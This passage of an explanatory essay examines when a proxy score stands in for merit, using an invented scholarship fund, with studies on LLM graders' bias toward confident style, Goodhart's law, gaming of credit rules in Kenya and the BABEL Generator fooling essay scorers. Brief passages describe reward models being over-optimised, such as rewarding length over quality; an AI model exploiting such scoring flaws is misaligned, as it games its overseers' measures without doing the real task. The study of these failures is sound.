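Coston also tested COMPAS, the reoffending score, with re-arrest within two years as the acceptable outcome. The score failed against both forbidden outcomes, being under 25 and being Black. For race, the p-value was 0.0255, just above Holm's limit of 0.025. The score would have passed if Coston had planned to test race alone.

Coston calls these results inconclusive. The test limits only the chance that a faulty score passes, so a sound score may still fail because the sample is small. The AUCs were also close, at 0.70 for re-arrest, 0.69 for age and 0.68 for race.

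The result for age was clear, with a p-value near 1, but base rates could explain much of it. Only a third of the defendants with the highest scores were under 25, and since younger defendants tend to score higher, the share among all defendants must be lower. If it was a quarter, random numbers would have predicted age with an average loss about 0.13 lower than for re-arrest, which is close to the difference of 0.14 that Coston measured.

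Passing the test would have proved little about COMPAS, because re-arrest depends on police behaviour as well as crime. The test works only if the acceptable outcomes reflect the target better than the forbidden one does, and it can't check whether they do. If the fund used its readers' old marks as the acceptable outcome and first language as the forbidden one, software that predicts those marks almost perfectly would probably pass, even if the readers had penalised second-language applicants.

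A pass also applies only to the outcome the auditor thought to test. The law-school model passed for gender but failed for race, and Coston would have missed the failure by testing gender alone. When a score fails, Coston advises developers to reconsider what they are predicting. Repeatedly adjusting and retesting the model would eventually produce a pass by chance.

### Editing the text

Correlations and losses compare different people, so they can't show whether the software responds to tone itself or to something correlated with it. An edit test can, because it changes one feature of a text and keeps the rest the same. In the invented example below, the fund changes one sentence in an applicant's statement.

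| Version | Sentence | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Perhaps my short film was not too bad, as it came second out of forty at the city festivel. | 52 |
| Confident rewrite | My short film was a clear success, taking second place out of forty at the city festival. | 60 |
| Hesitant again | Perhaps my short film was not too bad, as it came second out of forty at the city festival. | 54 |
| Confident, worse result | My short film was a clear success, taking thirty-eighth place out of forty at the city festival. | 59 |

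The confident rewrite scores 8 points more than the original, but it also corrects a spelling mistake. A hesitant rewrite that also corrects the spelling scores 54, which is 6 points less than the confident one, so tone accounts for 6 of the 8 points and spelling for 2. Dropping from second place to thirty-eighth lowers the applicant's score by 1 point.

Around 980 of the 10,000 applicants score within 6 points below the cut-off of about 66. Any one of them could win a scholarship by sounding more confident, provided the others didn't do the same.

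The result from one statement could be due to chance, so the fund should edit perhaps 100 statements drawn at random and average the differences in score. It should also vary the dialect, and vary the length by adding sentences that contain no new facts. Editing the content is just as important as editing the style, because a program that ignores tone completely might still give high marks to fluent nonsense. Adjusting for tone statistically, as some chatbot rankings do, takes less work than rewriting texts, but it can miss other differences between the texts.

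### Edits that change too much

Language models make it easy to rewrite thousands of texts, but they often change more than they should. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) measured how such changes affect reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, then told GPT-4o to make each review begin with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the typos. In one example the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which could be mistaken for an effect of the first letter.

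They solve this by rewriting each review twice. GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review so that it began with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Both rewrites had correct spelling, so comparing them isolated the effect of the vowel, which was zero. Across all the reviews, this method gave an effect close to zero however many typos the researchers added, while comparing originals with single rewrites gave an error that grew as they added more. The fund's "hesitant again" version uses the same method.

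The method works if accidental changes are equally likely in both directions and their effect on the score simply adds to that of the intended change. The first condition is doubtful for tone. A confident rewrite may turn "helped to edit the film" into "edited the film", and a hesitant rewrite may do the reverse, a difference that rewriting twice wouldn't cancel.

A language model asked to correct only grammar can still change the meaning. For *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues gave language models 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student argued that the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks, so perhaps America was not ready. Claude Haiku, asked for a grammar edit, wrote that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and removed "perhaps". The fund should therefore have people list the facts in the original and edited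 versions, without telling them which is which, and discard any pair whose lists differ.

### What edit tests have found

A language model told to ignore style may still mark answers down for it. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 60 correct answers in mathematics, programming and essay writing, and made ungrammatical, informal and non-native versions of each. Two language models, explicitly told not to penalise style, graded them out of 10. Informal essays lost 1.9 points with one model and 1.2 with the other, and essays with non-native phrasing lost 1.35 and 0.9. Grades for mathematics and programming hardly changed, perhaps because a model can check those answers directly. The study used only 20 essays, and both models date from 2024.

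In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on newer models. They had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in confident and hesitant styles, and in styles associated with native and non-native writers. Six other language models then reviewed each version separately.

All six models tended to score the confident version of a paper higher than the hesitant one. The tendency was strongest in Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored the confident version higher for 40 percent of papers and the hesitant version higher for 6 percent. It would have accepted 21 percent of the papers only in their confident version and 2.8 percent only in their hesitant version.

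Much of this seems to be a penalty for heavy hedging. The original papers contained 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, and the hesitant versions contained 13.6. All six reviewers scored the hesitant versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions above them. An author who already writes plainly might gain little from sounding more certain.

The reviewers showed no consistent preference between native and non-native styles. This could have meant that they were unbiased or that the rewrites were too subtle to reveal a bias. To check, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told three of the reviewers to give substantial weight to style, and those three then preferred the native version 2.2 to 6.8 times as often as the non-native one. The test can therefore detect a strong bias, which makes the original result more credible, but it could still have missed a weak one.

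The result on confidence depends on whether the rewrites preserved the content. Hedges are part of a scientific claim, since "may cause" is a weaker claim than "causes", and a reviewer could reasonably respond to the difference. Macharla Vasu and colleagues instructed the rewriting model to keep the strength of each claim, and checked the rewrites with software. On a measure of factual consistency with a maximum of 1, the confident versions scored 0.965 and the hesitant ones 0.895, or 0.935 once the researchers removed hedges and emphatic words. The hesitant versions may therefore have changed the content slightly more.

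### Distances between texts as measures of quality

Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared the content of each rewrite with its original using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. Every rewrite had a similarity to its original of at least 0.997, out of a maximum of 1. But two versions of a paper share a topic and most of their words, so they may score high even if their conclusions differ. The check is a strong test only if a version with a reversed conclusion would score much lower.

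Researchers also use distances between embeddings to measure novelty, creativity and bias. *The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these researchers just rename a distance as a social quality. An embedding mixes the quality of interest with topic, style and length, and the usual similarity measure compares all of these at once.

A small calculation shows how badly this can go. Suppose an embedding has a part for quality, c, with length 1, and a part for topic, z, with length 3. The cosine similarity of two texts is then

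(c₁·c₂ + z₁·z₂) / (1² + 3²).

Two texts on the same topic with opposite quality have a similarity of (−1 + 9)/10 = 0.8, while two texts of identical quality on unrelated topics have a similarity of (1 + 0)/10 = 0.1. If the fund looked for promising applicants by their similarity to past winners, it would mostly find people who wrote about the same topics.

In practice nobody knows which part of an embedding represents quality. Li and colleagues give a mathematical reason, using a model where independent, normally distributed factors generate each text. Rotating the axes produces new factors, each a mixture of the old ones, that explain the same texts equally well, so training on text alone can't show which mixture is quality. This proof doesn't apply directly to the fund's software, which learned from marks as well as text, but the software could learn from those marks only what the readers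 rewarded.

Li and colleagues examined 17 influential papers that proposed measures of social qualities. Eleven properly tested whether their measure or labels were consistent. None fully showed discriminant validity, though eleven offered partial evidence of it. The sample was small, and they did not report whether independent raters would have graded the papers the same way.

One recommended check is to test how well nuisance features such as topic and length predict the measure, and whether adding the measure improves predictions based on those features. For a measure of gratitude in online comments, length and punctuation explained only 2 percent of the variation, but topic explained 78 percent. Adding the measure to these features still raised the AUC for predicting human labels of gratitude from 0.966 to 0.983.

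The 78 percent figure is less damning than it looks, because Li and colleagues measured topic by the words in each comment, and a word like "thanks" counts toward the topic while also expressing gratitude. The fund would have the same problem if it treated all descriptions of prizes as a nuisance, because prizes are also evidence of good work.

Li and colleagues also propose a correction called counterfactual neutralization. A language model rewrites the text to remove the quality of interest while keeping everything else, and the researcher subtracts the rewritten version's score from the original's. Suppose the software gives the confident film statement 57 points without its festival result, and the hesitant one 51. Subtracting these from the original scores of 60 and 54 leaves 3 points each, so tone no longer affects the comparison. Li and colleagues did not try the correction in their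 gratitude example, and it would fail if the language model removed some of the confidence along with the festival result.

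## What happens to the link once the score is used

The fund measured its correlation of 0.375 among people who didn't yet know what the software rewards. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Strathern's "target" is whatever people try to raise, which for the fund would be the text score.)

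Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four forms.

| Form | How the link fails | What it would look like at the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking high scores also picks large errors | Winners' work is less exceptional than their scores |
| Extremal | Score and target are related differently at extreme scores | The very highest scores go to odd statements, not excellent applicants |
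| Adversarial | People with goals of their own act on the score | Applicants rewrite their statements to please the software |
| Causal | The institution changes something that moves the score but not the target | A writing course raises scores and leaves the work as it was |

The regressional and extremal forms can arise even if nobody changes their behaviour, because the fund picks only from the top of the list.

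### Picking only the highest scores

The winners' scores average 2.06 standard deviations above the pool's mean, but the quality of their work averages only 0.77 above. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this with picking basketball players by height alone, and describes it as the easiest form of the problem to overcome, because a selector can lower their expectations. If an applicant scores 70, two standard deviations above average, the fund should expect work 0.75 standard deviations above average, but this adjustment doesn't change who wins.

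If the errors follow a normal curve, choosing fewer winners still raises their average quality. With 100 scholarships instead of 500, it would rise from 0.77 to 1.00. The correlation between score and quality among the winners would fall from 0.15 to 0.12, so the score would be even less useful for picking out the best of them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call this combination "benign". They prove that as the cut-off rises, the correlation above it shrinks to zero while the average target keeps growing, even if the errors are related to the target. Their proof assumes that the target varies more than the error, which isn't true of the fund. But with normal curves, a positive correlation is enough for average quality to keep growing, because it rises in proportion to average score.

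The result is different if the errors are heavy-tailed, with extreme values much more common than on a normal curve. An enormous score is then most likely due to an enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average target above the cut-off eventually falls back to the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises, so selecting by score does no better than choosing at random. If the error's tail is light enough and the target has no upper limit, the average target grows without limit instead.

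Suppose a software fault gives a score of 100 to one statement in every hundred, regardless of the applicant's work, while the other scores still follow the normal curve. The correlation across the pool would fall only from 0.375 to 0.33, and a random sample of 300 would include about three faulty scores, so an audit could easily miss them. With 500 scholarships, 100 would go to applicants with faulty scores, and the winners' average quality would be 0.64. With only 100 scholarships, those applicants would win all of them, and the average quality would be zero.

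Heavy-tailed errors can even reverse the ranking near the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the score as the sum of quality and error. If the cut-off is m, an applicant with quality g needs an error of at least m − g to win. Suppose large errors follow a power law, so that the frequency of an error of size x falls as 1/x^β. For a high cut-off, the expected score of a winner with quality g is then

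m + (m − g)/(β − 2).

This is higher when g is lower, because weak applicants need larger errors to reach the cut-off, and those who reach it tend to overshoot by more.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb for such errors. At a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive. The rule can't be used here because it is based on the assumption that errors are small, and at the fund's correlation of 0.375 it would mean selecting at least 247 percent of applicants.

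The worst case is an error that tends to be largest for the worst candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the average target falls to its lowest possible value as the cut-off rises. The fund could see a mild version of this if weak applicants were the most likely to copy a template that the software badly overrates.

A high overall correlation doesn't protect against any of this. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated 100,000 algorithms for recommending content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever they have already seen. The developers' measure of satisfaction underestimated that shift, but it correlated at 0.8 with true satisfaction. The algorithm that scored highest on this measure achieved a true satisfaction of 986, while the best available algorithm achieved 56,539. They chose the set-up to show that such a failure is possible, so the result can't be used to estimate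 how common such failures are.

Checking for heavy tails is easy. Kwa and colleagues plotted the scores that two reward models gave to thousands of texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors were too. The fund can plot its 10,000 scores in the same way, unless the software rescales them to fit a curve, which would hide a heavy tail. Even a light-tailed plot wouldn't show that the highest scorers do the best work. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed for, an error that only a second instrument would reveal. Somebody at the fund should therefore read the 50 highest-scoring statements, and the panel should rate those applicants' work.

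### When applicants respond to the score

Gaming means changing the proxy to rank higher without changing the target. It damages the link only when some people gain more than others. If every applicant learned to write more confidently and gained 6 points, the same 500 people would win.

Suppose the gains are unrelated to the quality of the work but differ enough between applicants to double the variance of the scores. The standard deviation of the scores then rises by a factor of √2, while their covariance with quality stays the same, so the correlation falls from 0.375 to 0.27. The winners' average quality falls from 0.77 to 0.55 standard deviations above the pool, and the fund would lose more than a quarter of the benefit of using the score.

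Less extreme gaming can change who wins while barely lowering the winners' average quality, so a trustee who looked only at that average would see little sign of a problem. If a random half of the applicants rewrite their statements and gain 6 points each, the winners' average quality falls only from 0.77 to 0.74. But the rewriters' chance of a scholarship rises to 7.8 percent and everybody else's falls to 2.2 percent, so about 390 of the 500 scholarships go to rewriters.

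Economists model gaming by assuming that people weigh the reward for changing a behaviour against the cost. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) uses a version in which the cost rises with the square of the change. People change a behaviour by an amount equal to its weight in the rule divided by their personal cost of changing it, so someone whose cost is half as high changes it twice as much. The scores therefore come to reflect people's skill at gaming as well as the quality the institution wants.

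### A field experiment in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues tested this model on 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, where lenders use phone records to decide who gets small loans. Gaming was already a problem there. They retell a Bloomberg story about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study a lender's approvals, then took $30,000 in a day.

The researchers couldn't legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded how people used their phones and paid them accordingly. In the first stage, they paid participants for single behaviours, such as 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, to learn how easily people could change each one. Payment affected the number of texts people sent 49 times as strongly as it affected the number of people they called during working hours. A participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change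 behaviour as one at the 10th.

In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whose phone use made them look like a certain kind of person, such as a high earner. The researchers used two kinds of rule to guess these characteristics. The standard rules used whatever best predicted the characteristic when people had no reason to change their behaviour. The robust rules gave less weight to behaviours that were easy to change. For example, the standard rule for income deducted 0.40 cents for each text sent, while the robust rule deducted 0.11 cents. The researchers randomly decided which rule applied to each person and whether that person saw the formula.

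| Typical error in payments, all characteristics together | Formula secret | Formula disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Robust rules | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosure therefore raised the standard rules' error by 23 percent. The robust rules' error after disclosure was only 9.3 percent higher than that of the secret standard rules. When the formula was secret, the small difference in error between the two kinds of rule could easily have been due to chance.

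People who didn't know the formula were poor at gaming it. On average, about 61 percent of the behaviours the researchers examined moved in the wrong direction, compared with 26 percent among those who saw it. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites an earlier report of the experiment as evidence against theories that assume everyone responds perfectly to a rule.

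The experiment shows that people react to a rule they can see, but its percentages may not carry over to other settings. Phone use explained less than 3 percent of the variation in participants' incomes, so predictions based on it had little accuracy to lose. Participants also had only a week to respond to each offer, whereas scholarship applicants can share advice from one year to the next.

### Rewording for machines

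Companies have similarly adapted the language of their financial reports. Investors' software often judges a report's tone by counting negative words. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied American companies before and after a list of words that count as negative in finance was published in 2011. After that, companies whose reports attracted many automated downloads used fewer of the listed words, but they did not cut back on words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary classed as negative.

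If these companies had just had better news to report, both sets of words should have become rarer. The difference between the two lists is good evidence that companies were writing for the software, although nobody randomly assigned companies to machine readers. This study is closer to the fund's situation than the Kenyan study is, because changing a word takes almost no effort and doesn't change the company's finances. Applicants can now use a chatbot to make the same kind of change.

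### When effort improves the target

People sometimes raise a score by improving what it is meant to measure rather than by gaming it. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) point out in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the Kenyan study, that an exam may lead students to study and learn general knowledge. If the fund's software gave credit for finished projects, applicants who finished their projects to earn it would improve both their scores and their work.

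Effort can also help by revealing who is good. In some of the researchers' simulations, gaming made predictions more accurate because the people whom the rule was looking for found it easier to change their behaviour. For the fund, suppose again that applicants' gains add as much variance as the original scores had, but that the gains are related to the original scores only through quality. If the gains correlate with quality at r, the new correlation between score and quality is

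(0.375 + r)/√(2 + 0.75r).

This is 0.27 at r = 0, as before, and 0.57 at r = 0.5, much higher than the original 0.375. It matches the original when r is about 0.17, so even a weak tendency for better applicants to gain more would make the score more useful.

Whether the fund reaches that point depends on what its software gives points for. Better artists may well be quicker to finish a project, but there's no obvious reason they should be better at removing "perhaps" from a sentence. In the edit tests, tone was worth 6 points, while coming second instead of thirty-eighth at a festival was worth 1. The fund would get more useful effort from applicants if it swapped those weights and checked the festival results.

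### Possible defences against gaming

Putting less weight on inputs that are easy to change requires estimating how easy each one is to change. Surveys are cheaper than experiments but less dependable. In their study's online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) use their model to predict how well disclosed rules would perform if they had asked people how hard the inputs are to change instead of measuring it. The survey-based rule would achieve about four-fifths of the experimental rule's improvement over the standard rule for income, but none of it for intelligence.

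Many institutions keep their rules secret and retrain the software periodically. Secrecy helped in Kenya, but it conflicts with an applicant's wish to know why they were rejected. Retraining can also fail. In one of the 2025 simulations, a standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once people responded to it. A retrained rule had an error of 1,491 in use, and the next one had 4,215. After a thousand rounds the errors were still swinging, although each new rule looked accurate on the data that produced it. A robust rule had an error of about 7. The researchers picked an example in which gaming does great damage, and retraining does stabilize in some others.

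In *Improving Information*, Frankel and Kartik recommend a flatter rule, which gives the data less weight than seems justified. People then have less reason to game the rule, so the data become more informative. This tempts the institution to raise the weight again, which would bring the gaming back, so it has to commit to the flatter rule in advance. The partial lottery is one way for the fund to do this. If the fund draws winners from the 2,000 highest scorers, an extra 6 points can raise an applicant's chance from zero to 25 percent at most, compared with 100 percent under a strict cut-off.

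### When a change raises the score and lowers the target

An institution that scores people is likely to use the score to judge its own projects too. A surrogate is an early or easily measured outcome that people use to judge whether a change improved one that comes later or is harder to measure. If the fund offered applicants a writing workshop and took higher text scores as a sign of success, the text score would be a surrogate for the quality of the applicants' work.

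A correlation between the score and the target can mislead because the two may share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of a reward model that learns to score long answers higher because informative answers tend to be long. Selecting for a high reward then produces longer answers that are no better.

Raising the score can also make the work worse. Suppose the fund assigns half the applicants at random to a workshop that raises their text scores by 5 points. The workshop takes up evenings they would have spent on their portfolios, so each person's work ends up 0.1 standard deviations worse.

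| | Average text score | Average quality of work | Correlation within the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 50 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Workshop | 55 | −0.1 | 0.375 |

The workshop makes the work worse. The fund might have expected an improvement of 0.19 standard deviations, because it knows that people who score 5 points higher tend to do work that much better. Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a change raises a surrogate that is positively correlated with the target but lowers the target itself. Checking the correlation again after the workshop wouldn't reveal the problem, because the correlation is the same in both groups.

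Three conditions together rule the paradox out:

1. At any given score, people do equally good work on average with and without the workshop.
2. Average quality never falls as the score rises.
3. For every possible score, the workshop leaves at least as large a share of people above it as before.

To see why, let m(s) be the average quality of people with score s. Under the first condition, m(s) is the same in both groups, so a group's average quality is the sum of m(s) × (share of the group with score s) over all scores. Under the second condition, m(s) never falls as s rises. Under the third, the workshop only moves people towards higher scores, so the sum can't fall.

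The workshop in the table breaks the first condition. People who score 55 after the workshop do work that averages −0.1, while people who score 55 without it average 0.19.

Meeting the first two conditions isn't enough if only the average score rises. Suppose quality follows the earlier plateau, rising by 0.75 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score up to 50 and no further. A workshop adds 10 points to everyone above 50 and takes 5 from everyone below. The average score rises by 2.5 points, but the work of the upper half doesn't improve and the work of the lower half falls by 0.375, so average quality falls by 0.19. (If quality rose in a straight line throughout, a higher average score would be enough.)

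The first condition is the hard one to check in practice. The fund would need the panel to rate work from both groups, and those ratings would already show whether the workshop had helped, without the surrogate. A surrogate therefore saves effort only if evidence from earlier changes applies to the next one.

### Predicting unpaid bills at Meta

Meta has used evidence of this kind. One of its teams runs experiments to see how changes affect revenue after unpaid bills, but this takes at least 60 days to become known. A model predicts it immediately. Darmon and colleagues compared the effects on predicted and actual outcomes in 22 past experiments, which tested 27 versions of a change, or "arms", between them. (They altered these figures for confidentiality too.)

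The predictions were too noisy to pass the precision checks for individual cases. Across the 27 arms, however, the predicted effects accounted for 82 percent of the variation in the actual effects (R²). When the predicted effect was one unit larger, the actual effect was 0.98 units larger on average. The predicted and actual effects had the same direction in 23 of the 27 arms.

The model did worse when the researchers left out each arm in turn and predicted its effect from the rest. Its predictions were off by 0.84 on average, about twice the typical standard error of 0.41 in a single arm. Darmon and colleagues attribute this to noise in the 60-day outcome. They approved the prediction for deciding whether a change helps or harms, but not for estimating by how much. The team still waits for the actual outcome when it needs a precise estimate. It now uses the prediction in about 300 experiments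 a year.

It is sensible to approve the proxy only for predicting the direction of an effect, but 85 percent agreement across 27 arms is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the arms were independent, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 67 to 94 percent. The importance of the disagreements depends on their size, since a wrong sign matters little when the effect is close to zero. The researchers found no sign that the relation varied between experiments more than chance would produce, but with only 27 noisy arms they could have missed some variation.

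The past experiments also can't show that the link would hold for a new type of change. Darmon and colleagues say their checks establish statistical agreement, not causation. If a future change raised customers' predicted reliability without making them pay, the surrogate paradox could still occur.

The nonpayment model is poor on individual cases, but its errors largely cancel out in comparisons between large groups. The fund's text score might have the opposite strengths. The fund gives scholarships to individuals, so errors about individuals determine who wins, and a good record on average effects would not justify using a score to rank applicants.

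### What to watch after launch

An obvious plan is to recalculate the correlation every year and act if it falls. *Better Call Reward* (2026) proposes a similar measure for training language models on legal questions. It tracks the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a moving window of recent cases, and treats a drift from 1 towards 0 as a warning. The fund's correlation with the panel's ratings started at only 0.30, so the fund would have to look for a fall from that level. It would also have to use a random sample of applicants, because the correlation among winners is low even when nothing is wrong.

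The fund would probably notice gaming too late. If gaming doubled the variance of the scores, their correlation with the panel's ratings would fall from 0.30 to 0.21. If the panel rated 300 people a year, a comparison of two years would have only about a 20 percent chance of detecting that fall. The panel would have to rate almost 1,800 people each year to raise the chance to 80 percent.

The fund would get a much earlier warning from the scores themselves, which it has for everybody. If their variance doubled, the standard deviation would rise from 10 to 14, and about 1,200 applicants would score above the old cut-off instead of 500. This comparison works only if the fund keeps the same version of the software and doesn't rescale the scores each year. It can check this by scoring a fixed set of old statements again.

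Higher scores could also mean that better applicants have applied, so the fund needs evidence about their work. Each year the panel could rate the work of 300 randomly chosen applicants, along with some pieces from the year before in case its standards have shifted. The same 300 people could write a short statement under supervision. If scores on the submitted statements rise from year to year relative to scores on the supervised ones, applicants are probably getting more help or learning what raises the score.

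| What to watch | Whose data | Start a new audit if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants above last year's cut-off | Everyone | It rises from 5 percent to more than 6 |
| Gap between scores for submitted and supervised statements | Random sample of 300 | It grows by more than 1 point |
| Quality of work at the same text score | Random sample of 300 | It falls by more than 0.15 standard deviations |
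| Scholarships to second-language applicants | All winners | They fall from about 100 to fewer than 75 |
| The software, the question applicants answer, and who applies | The fund's own records | Any of them changes substantially |

The numerical limits are close to the largest changes that chance would usually produce from one year to the next. With four such limits, the fund should still expect a false alarm about once in ten years.

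The last row matters because a link that holds for one population may not hold for another. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) discusses a popular test in which people judge emotions from photographs of eyes. Researchers in many countries combine its 36 answers into one score, although the pattern of answers can differ even between ethnic and linguistic groups within a country. Psychologists' guidelines advise researchers to estimate reliability and validity again in each new sample where possible. If the fund began accepting applications from abroad, it should re-estimate both for the new applicants before ranking anyone.

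Results can improve after launch even if the score isn't working. In 2017 New Jersey began giving judges an algorithmic risk assessment to advise on pre-trial release, and Liu and colleagues report that pre-trial detention has since fallen by 67 percent. But they caution that it is hard to separate the effects of such tools from those of wider prosecution reforms. The fund's winners might likewise improve because word of the scholarship has spread to better artists. In that case, the panel's ratings of random applicants would also rise, showing that the whole pool had improved and not just the winners.

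When one of the limits is crossed, the fund should first repeat the comparison with the panel, including the checks by group and the edit tests. It shouldn't start by retraining the software on the latest statements, because applicants may have gamed them. If the next awards are due before the results are ready, the fund can draw the winners by lottery from a wider band of scores, which limits both the damage from a broken link and the reward for gaming the score.

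## Written text as a stand-in for merit

Researchers began scoring essays by computer in the 1960s, and employers now score CVs, cover letters and recorded interviews in much the same way. How much can be learned about the writer from a score depends on what the institution wants to know, which features of the text affect the score, and whether anyone has checked the score against evidence from outside the text.

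### Sixty years of essay scoring

In the 1966 article "The Imminence of Grading Essays by Computer", the American educational psychologist Ellis Page proposed a way to relieve English teachers of their marking. He separated the intrinsic qualities of an essay, or "trins", from approximations that a computer could count, or "proxes". Fluency was a trin, and its prox was the number of words. Variation in word length stood in for good diction, since rarer words tend to be longer, and the number of prepositions and relative pronouns stood in for complex sentences.

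Page's program used regression to find the weighted sum of proxes that best predicted the marks human judges had given to a set of essays, then applied the same weights to new essays. Its scores matched the judges' marks about as well as the judges' marks matched one another. Later developers treated this kind of agreement as proof that their software worked.

An essay-scoring program can agree with a teacher as closely as another teacher does and still miss much of what teachers agree about. There was some reason to accept this level of agreement as the standard, since nobody can observe the quality of writing directly and schools already relied on teachers' marks. But suppose two graders' marks correlate at 0.5, because half the variance in each grader's marks comes from a judgment that all graders share and half from that grader's own errors. Each grader then correlates with the shared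 judgment at √0.5, or 0.71. If a program correlates with the shared judgment at ρ, and its errors are unrelated to the graders', it correlates with any one grader at 0.71ρ. It matches the graders' 0.5 when ρ is 0.71, which still leaves out half the variance in the shared judgment. A school can reduce graders' errors by averaging the marks of more graders, but the program makes the same errors every time, and students can learn what they are.

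In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT, and several students built the BABEL Generator to exploit such errors in automated essay scoring. It takes up to three keywords and produces an essay of grammatical nonsense full of rare words. Commercial scoring programs, including e-rater, gave these essays high marks. The Educational Testing Service (ETS) uses e-rater to help mark the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school. Teachers would not have agreed with those marks. The programs' marks had matched teachers' marks on sincere essays, in which long words and long paragraphs usually come with an argument.

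ETS replied that a human reader also marks every GRE essay, and that another reader steps in if the two marks differ too much. This is a good defence of the GRE, but not of software that marks alone. One of the company's researchers added that a student clever enough to include everything the software looks for would be writing well. That is plausible if the student has to do the work, but Perelman's BABEL program did it automatically. ETS researchers later built a filter that recognises BABEL essays, which deals with one source of nonsense.

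### Language models as graders

A language model can respond to an essay's argument as well as its surface features, which should make it harder to fool with nonsense. Researchers still judge these models mainly by how well they agree with human graders, and some recent results suggest that the graders' scores are also flawed measures of merit.

In *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), human graders' marks had a correlation of 0.73 with essay length. A program that only counted words would therefore have agreed quite well with the graders. The language models' scores depended much less on length, with a correlation of 0.42 for the median model. Across seven essay questions, the models agreed best with the graders on the questions where the graders' marks depended least on length.

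*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a similar correlation of 0.71 between human marks and length in a public collection of essays. It concludes that people tend to confuse length with quality, while the model follows the marking criteria more closely. Graders may be making that mistake, or longer essays may be better because they develop more points, and the marks alone can't show which explanation is true. An edit test that lengthened essays without adding content could help distinguish them. If graders do overvalue length, a model that ignored it would judge essays better but agree less with the graders.

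The models in *Close in Order, Off in Scale* also used less of the marking scale than people did. Suppose essays earn marks from 1 to 6, spread evenly around an average of 3.5, and a model halves every essay's distance from that average. A 6 becomes 4.75 and a 1 becomes 2.25. The average error is zero and the ranking is perfect, but no essay would reach a pass mark of 5, even if it had earned a 5 or 6.

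*LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* found that language models tended to mark essays lower than people did, while *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that some models were harsh and others lenient. A school can correct either pattern by recalibrating the scores against its own graders' marks. The largest disagreements with human graders are harder to fix. They were uncommon, but different models tended to have them on the same essays, so averaging several models' scores would leave many of them in place.

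A school would have to repeat this work whenever it changed the system. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution, so a good result at one university is weak evidence for another.

Software has done better with essays written for a French-language certificate. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) reports that it outperformed human raters on every metric and found no bias by language, gender or task in the main set of essays. One likely reason is that the exam is meant to measure command of French, which includes vocabulary and grammar. A model that learns from many raters can also average out their individual habits. When raters disagreed about an essay, the software still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seem to have used other information too. The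 paper suggests combining software with human raters.

### Votes and clicks in place of marks

Websites often use audience reactions to measure the quality of a text. Das and Cui (2019), in *Comparison of Quality Indicators in User-generated Content*, treated a tweet as high in quality if anybody had retweeted it, and tried to predict this for 110,000 tweets. A model that used each tweet's topics, parts of speech and length was right 57.0 percent of the time, and one that used only the author's popularity and activity was right 58.1 percent of the time. Always predicting no retweets would have been right 54.6 percent of the time. Retweets are a poor label for a tweet's quality because they also depend on how many people see it.

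Das and Cui used PageRank, a measure of a paper's importance in the citation network, as the label for research papers. Textual features raised accuracy only from 64.1 to 68.0 percent. With background information about the paper and its authors, accuracy reached 86.3 percent, but that information included the number of citations each paper had received. PageRank is calculated from citations, so the citation count already contained much of the information in the label.

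Online shops can use such predictions to decide which reviews to show first. *AutoQual* (Lan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose features of a good review, such as actionable advice, and to create tools to measure them. It then keeps the ten features that together best predict a quality score. For Amazon, the score was votes for helpfulness, and for the Chinese platform Meituan, it was the share of people who clicked on the review.

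On Meituan, predictions from the ten features correlated at 0.57 with the click rate. When the researchers asked a language model to score the reviews directly, its scores correlated at only 0.12. They take the low correlation as a failure of the model, but it could also mean that the most clicked reviews aren't the best ones.

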